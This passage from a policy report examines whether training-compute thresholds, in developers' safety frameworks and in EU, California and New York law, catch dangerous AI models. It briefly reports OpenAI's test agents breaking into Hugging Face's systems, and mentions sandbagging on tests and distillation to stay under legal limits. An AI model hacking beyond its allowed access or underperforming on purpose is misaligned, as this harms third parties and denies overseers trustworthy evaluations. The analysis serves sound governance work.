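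The other two ratios are more useful, but they leave doubt about whether the acceleration reached the threshold of a doubling, because 1.86 is just below it and 2.00 is exactly on it. METR's later estimate of 1.9 leaves the same doubt, because its interval includes values above and below 2. Anthropic's threshold also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the rise at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers, whereas METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to help from AI. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

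The slope ratio also cannot replace a schedule for dangerous-capability tests, because it describes a model that already exists and, like any broad index, would barely change if only hacking ability jumped.

### The case for keeping a compute trigger

The best argument for a compute trigger is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and some safeguards have to be ready by then. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protection against theft before the company trained a model at the next level of danger. Testing cannot provide that much warning, because the model does not exist yet.

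Rules tied to release can also come too late. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards at every stage of training. Axios reports that these now include higher safeguards when the company scales up post-training. In effect, OpenAI is again treating more compute as a reason for more caution, though no longer mainly pre-training compute.

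A compute trigger also adjusts to the speed of progress, unlike a fixed schedule. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute grows about 4-fold in six months, so Anthropic's old 4-fold trigger and a six-month schedule would require tests about equally often. If the pace doubled, as in Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, effective compute would grow 15-fold in six months. The 4-fold trigger would then require tests about every three months rather than every six.

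Physical compute is also hard to game. A model can deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, but it cannot reduce the number of operations that went into its training. Effective compute is easier to manipulate because the developer estimates the contribution of better methods. A developer that wanted to avoid a round of tests could choose favourable benchmarks or weights. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter thezvi, warned of a related danger, that a company which treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily satisfy them without becoming safer.

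These advantages justify using effective compute as a reason to add tests, but not to skip them. Automated tests are cheap compared with training. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so running 100 tasks once would cost around $1,000. A developer could afford to run them on every important checkpoint and after every major change in tools or fine-tuning. It could then run the slower, more expensive tests whenever effective compute, elapsed time or the score on any dangerous skill passed a set limit.

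Under such a rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programming score could have triggered a full assessment even though its effective compute did not. Repeating the hacking tests on the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have revealed the improvement that AISI found. GPT-4.5's compute would have triggered a full assessment, although the model could do almost nothing on professional hacking challenges. OpenAI would have done some unnecessary testing, but that is a much less serious mistake than missing a dangerous model.

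## Can training-compute thresholds in law catch the dangerous models?

Governments also use compute to decide which AI models need scrutiny. Their thresholds are fixed amounts of training compute, not effective compute, so they don't account for better methods. New models just below a legal threshold therefore become more capable every year.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the legal text as of 27 July 2026, states that any general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Such a model is classified as having "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate a model below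 the threshold as having systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the same threshold, with a lower one of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Distillation |
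|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | counted | teacher's own training not counted |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | counted | no specific rule |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | not specified | covered if the new model's compute cost over $5 million |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | not specified | not specified |

New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's. None of the four counts the compute used to run a finished model.

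The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed explanation of which compute to count. Developers should include all compute that directly changes the model's parameters, and the compute for generating private training data. If they generate 100 samples and train on the best 10, all 100 count. They can leave out safety tests, the training of reward models, and exploratory research that leads to more efficient methods. That research raises effective compute, but the legal total includes neither the compute it uses nor the efficiency it adds.

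Distillation can keep a capable model well below the EU threshold. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the teacher can generate a trillion tokens of training text for 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, uses another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The compute that legally counts toward the student is therefore 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, although much of the student's skill may come from a teacher far above the threshold.

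Counting reinforcement learning can also decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That reason is now out of date. Reflection AI's Beam used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors. If each processor can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, running them at 11% of that speed would have taken Beam's total past 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual rate is unknown, so Beam could be on either side.

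### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. If better methods have since multiplied effective compute by 3 to 6 each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 27 to 216 times as much in 2023. To catch models of the same capability in 2026, the threshold would have to be between 5 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The lower figure is below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

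But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with them would have to *rise* at the same rate. After one year, a threshold that tracked capability and one that tracked the frontier would differ by a factor of 15 to 30. Heim and Koessler recognise this conflict. Lowering the threshold brings in start-ups and universities, while raising it means accepting more risk from the models it no longer covers.

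European governments have mostly argued for a higher compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). However, the Commission gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

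By April, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ after the EU amended the act in July. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

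The legal definition of high-impact capabilities covers those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview might therefore no longer qualify in a few years, even though it would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved.

### The argument for a first filter

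Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models for testing, then using the test results to decide which safeguards a developer needs. They don't claim that compute itself measures risk. Because selecting by compute is crude, it should lead mainly to light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator. They compare this approach to US environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller risk assessment.

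Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can check how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Large amounts are expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, assuming fairly optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and experiments.

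Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the link between compute and risk is poorly understood and changing quickly. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with over 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the point, because small models often train on much more text and so the gap in compute is narrower. But better data and methods clearly explain part of the improvement.

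Hooker also argues that nobody has justified the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ thresholds with evidence about when particular dangers appear. Fixed limits work for measures like birth weight, whose distribution hardly changes from year to year, but the relationship between compute and performance changes constantly. Forecasters cannot yet predict when a particular model will cross a dangerous threshold, which supports her argument.

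Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the thresholds' purpose. They see a threshold as a filter, which can be useful without a precise link to risk, and regulators can update the number as the link changes. They expected any change to be gradual, and thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. The second prediction has held up poorly for some skills. For example, OpenAI's deep research was far better at professional hacking challenges than GPT-4.5.

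Even so, a threshold doesn't have to rank the models above it. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were probably both well over 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator would have had both tested, even though compute ranked them in the wrong order. Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and almost certainly over the threshold too. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest for models near or below the threshold. Outsiders can't check how often the threshold fails there, because developers publish so few training-compute figures.

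### Small models with one dangerous skill

Beam was among the top models on text-only virology questions. Whatever its exact training compute, this result shows that a model near or below the threshold can be very strong in one hazardous field. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, matched a version of GPT-4o at persuasion when a reward model chose its replies. OpenAI also gives two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 a High rating for biological and chemical risk, though it hasn't published their training compute.

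If a threshold misses such a model, the public may get no warning, because the developer doesn't have to notify anyone. And if the developer releases the parameters, nobody can recall them. However, a dangerous skill will often appear in a large model first, and regulators could use the time before smaller models have it too. Suppose a skill first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. How soon a model below each threshold could have the same skill depends on how fast the required compute falls.

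| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 26 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months |

The last two rates come from MIRI's estimate, which may be the best guide to how quickly small models catch up because it includes some of the benefit of distillation. At those rates, a regulator with a 10²⁶ threshold would have five to seven months. This assumes that the skill improves at the same rate as general capability, and a developer that trained a small model specifically for hacking could be much faster.

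### Models that become dangerous after training

A model can also become more dangerous when its developer or users add tools, fine-tuning or longer runs. When AISI gave the best models larger token budgets, their cyber horizon grew about sevenfold, but this would not have changed their compute totals under any law.

The EU has partly dealt with this problem for models already over the threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, and the developer must keep assessing its risks while it is in use. Later training also adds to the total, so a model that starts below 10²⁵ can cross the threshold. In these cases, the main danger is an outdated assessment, which is easier to correct than a missing one.

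The rule is much weaker when someone else modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1%, more than 300 times below that limit. The Commission set the limit high so that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't turn thousands of small companies into regulated developers. That goal is reasonable, but the limit also leaves out modifications that use little compute and restore dangerous knowledge or train a model to hack.

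The original developer could reduce this risk by testing what its model can do after fine-tuning and with large token budgets. Heim and Koessler recommend such tests, and suggest that regulators could lower the threshold about tenfold to allow for future improvements after pre-training. That margin would cover many of the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated, but not the gain from AISI's longer runs, which was equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in effective compute.

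### Large models that pose little danger

GPT-4.5 used a great deal of compute but had little hacking skill. Testing such a model takes time and money, but it may still be worthwhile because reasoning training could later make the same network far more capable.

If tens of models pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's staff will have less time for each, and Hooker warns that governments already lack technical experts. A threshold that is too low could therefore cause regulators to miss something important in a model they are supposed to be watching.

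The EU lets developers contest the classification by submitting benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that a model is not among the most advanced. The duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, which is sensible because safeguards can fail or be removed, especially from a model that anyone can download. But a developer could win by showing that its model is behind the frontier *in general*, so the Commission would also need to ask for results on hacking and biology.

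### Other ways to choose models for testing

The most direct alternative is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would ruin start-ups and waste thousands of tests on harmless models. The argument is weak for hacking, where automated tests are cheap, but it still applies to biology, where the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. Cheap automated tests could therefore supplement a compute threshold, with slower tests only for models that score well on the automated ones. But the tests would come too late to protect a model during training, and a developer could make its model look weak by using a poor scaffold.

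Regulators could instead focus on the developer. SB 53 places stricter duties on companies that train a model over the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. A rule based on revenue alone would cover a large company's small models, its internal models and any changes it makes after training, which a rule based on one model's compute can miss. But it would miss a well-funded start-up with little revenue. Transformer points out that spending on a model and its number of users track performance less closely than compute does, and that user numbers are known only after release.

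A fixed spending threshold would go out of date faster than a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. With methods improving threefold a year, the effective compute that the same money buys would grow about 4.2-fold a year.

A lower threshold for a particular field makes sense if compute predicts danger in that field, but Biden's threshold for biology shows how hard it is to set one. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM already exceeded the limit sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower limit by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute limit suited specialised biological tools, because these tools depend more on data quality and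 need about 100 times less compute than general models. The experiment with filtered training text suggests that a rule based on sensitive data would track biological hazard more closely than a compute threshold, but regulators would find it harder to check.

Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with measures of risk, such as tests of biological skill. This would keep the number of cases manageable and stop the threshold from becoming obsolete. But developers would have to test many models to calculate the ranking, and a company could not know before training whether its model would be in the top group. The number of models examined would also depend on the number released rather than the number that were dangerous.

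Heim and Koessler mention a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, it would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could predict it more easily, but every record-breaking run would raise it and exempt more models from scrutiny, including any that better methods had made more dangerous. Heim and Koessler also advise against putting effective compute itself into law for now, because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders would struggle to verify a company's figure.

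The Commission could designate a dangerous model that every numerical rule missed. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can consider the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users. However, it has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it is unclear whether exceptional skill in one hazardous field would be enough.

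The Commission also has to learn that the model exists, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold. Designating an open-weight model after release would be too late to stop people from copying the weights. Designation would work better if the AI Office, which enforces these rules, ran cheap tests of hacking and biology capabilities on new open models as soon as they appeared, whatever their training compute.
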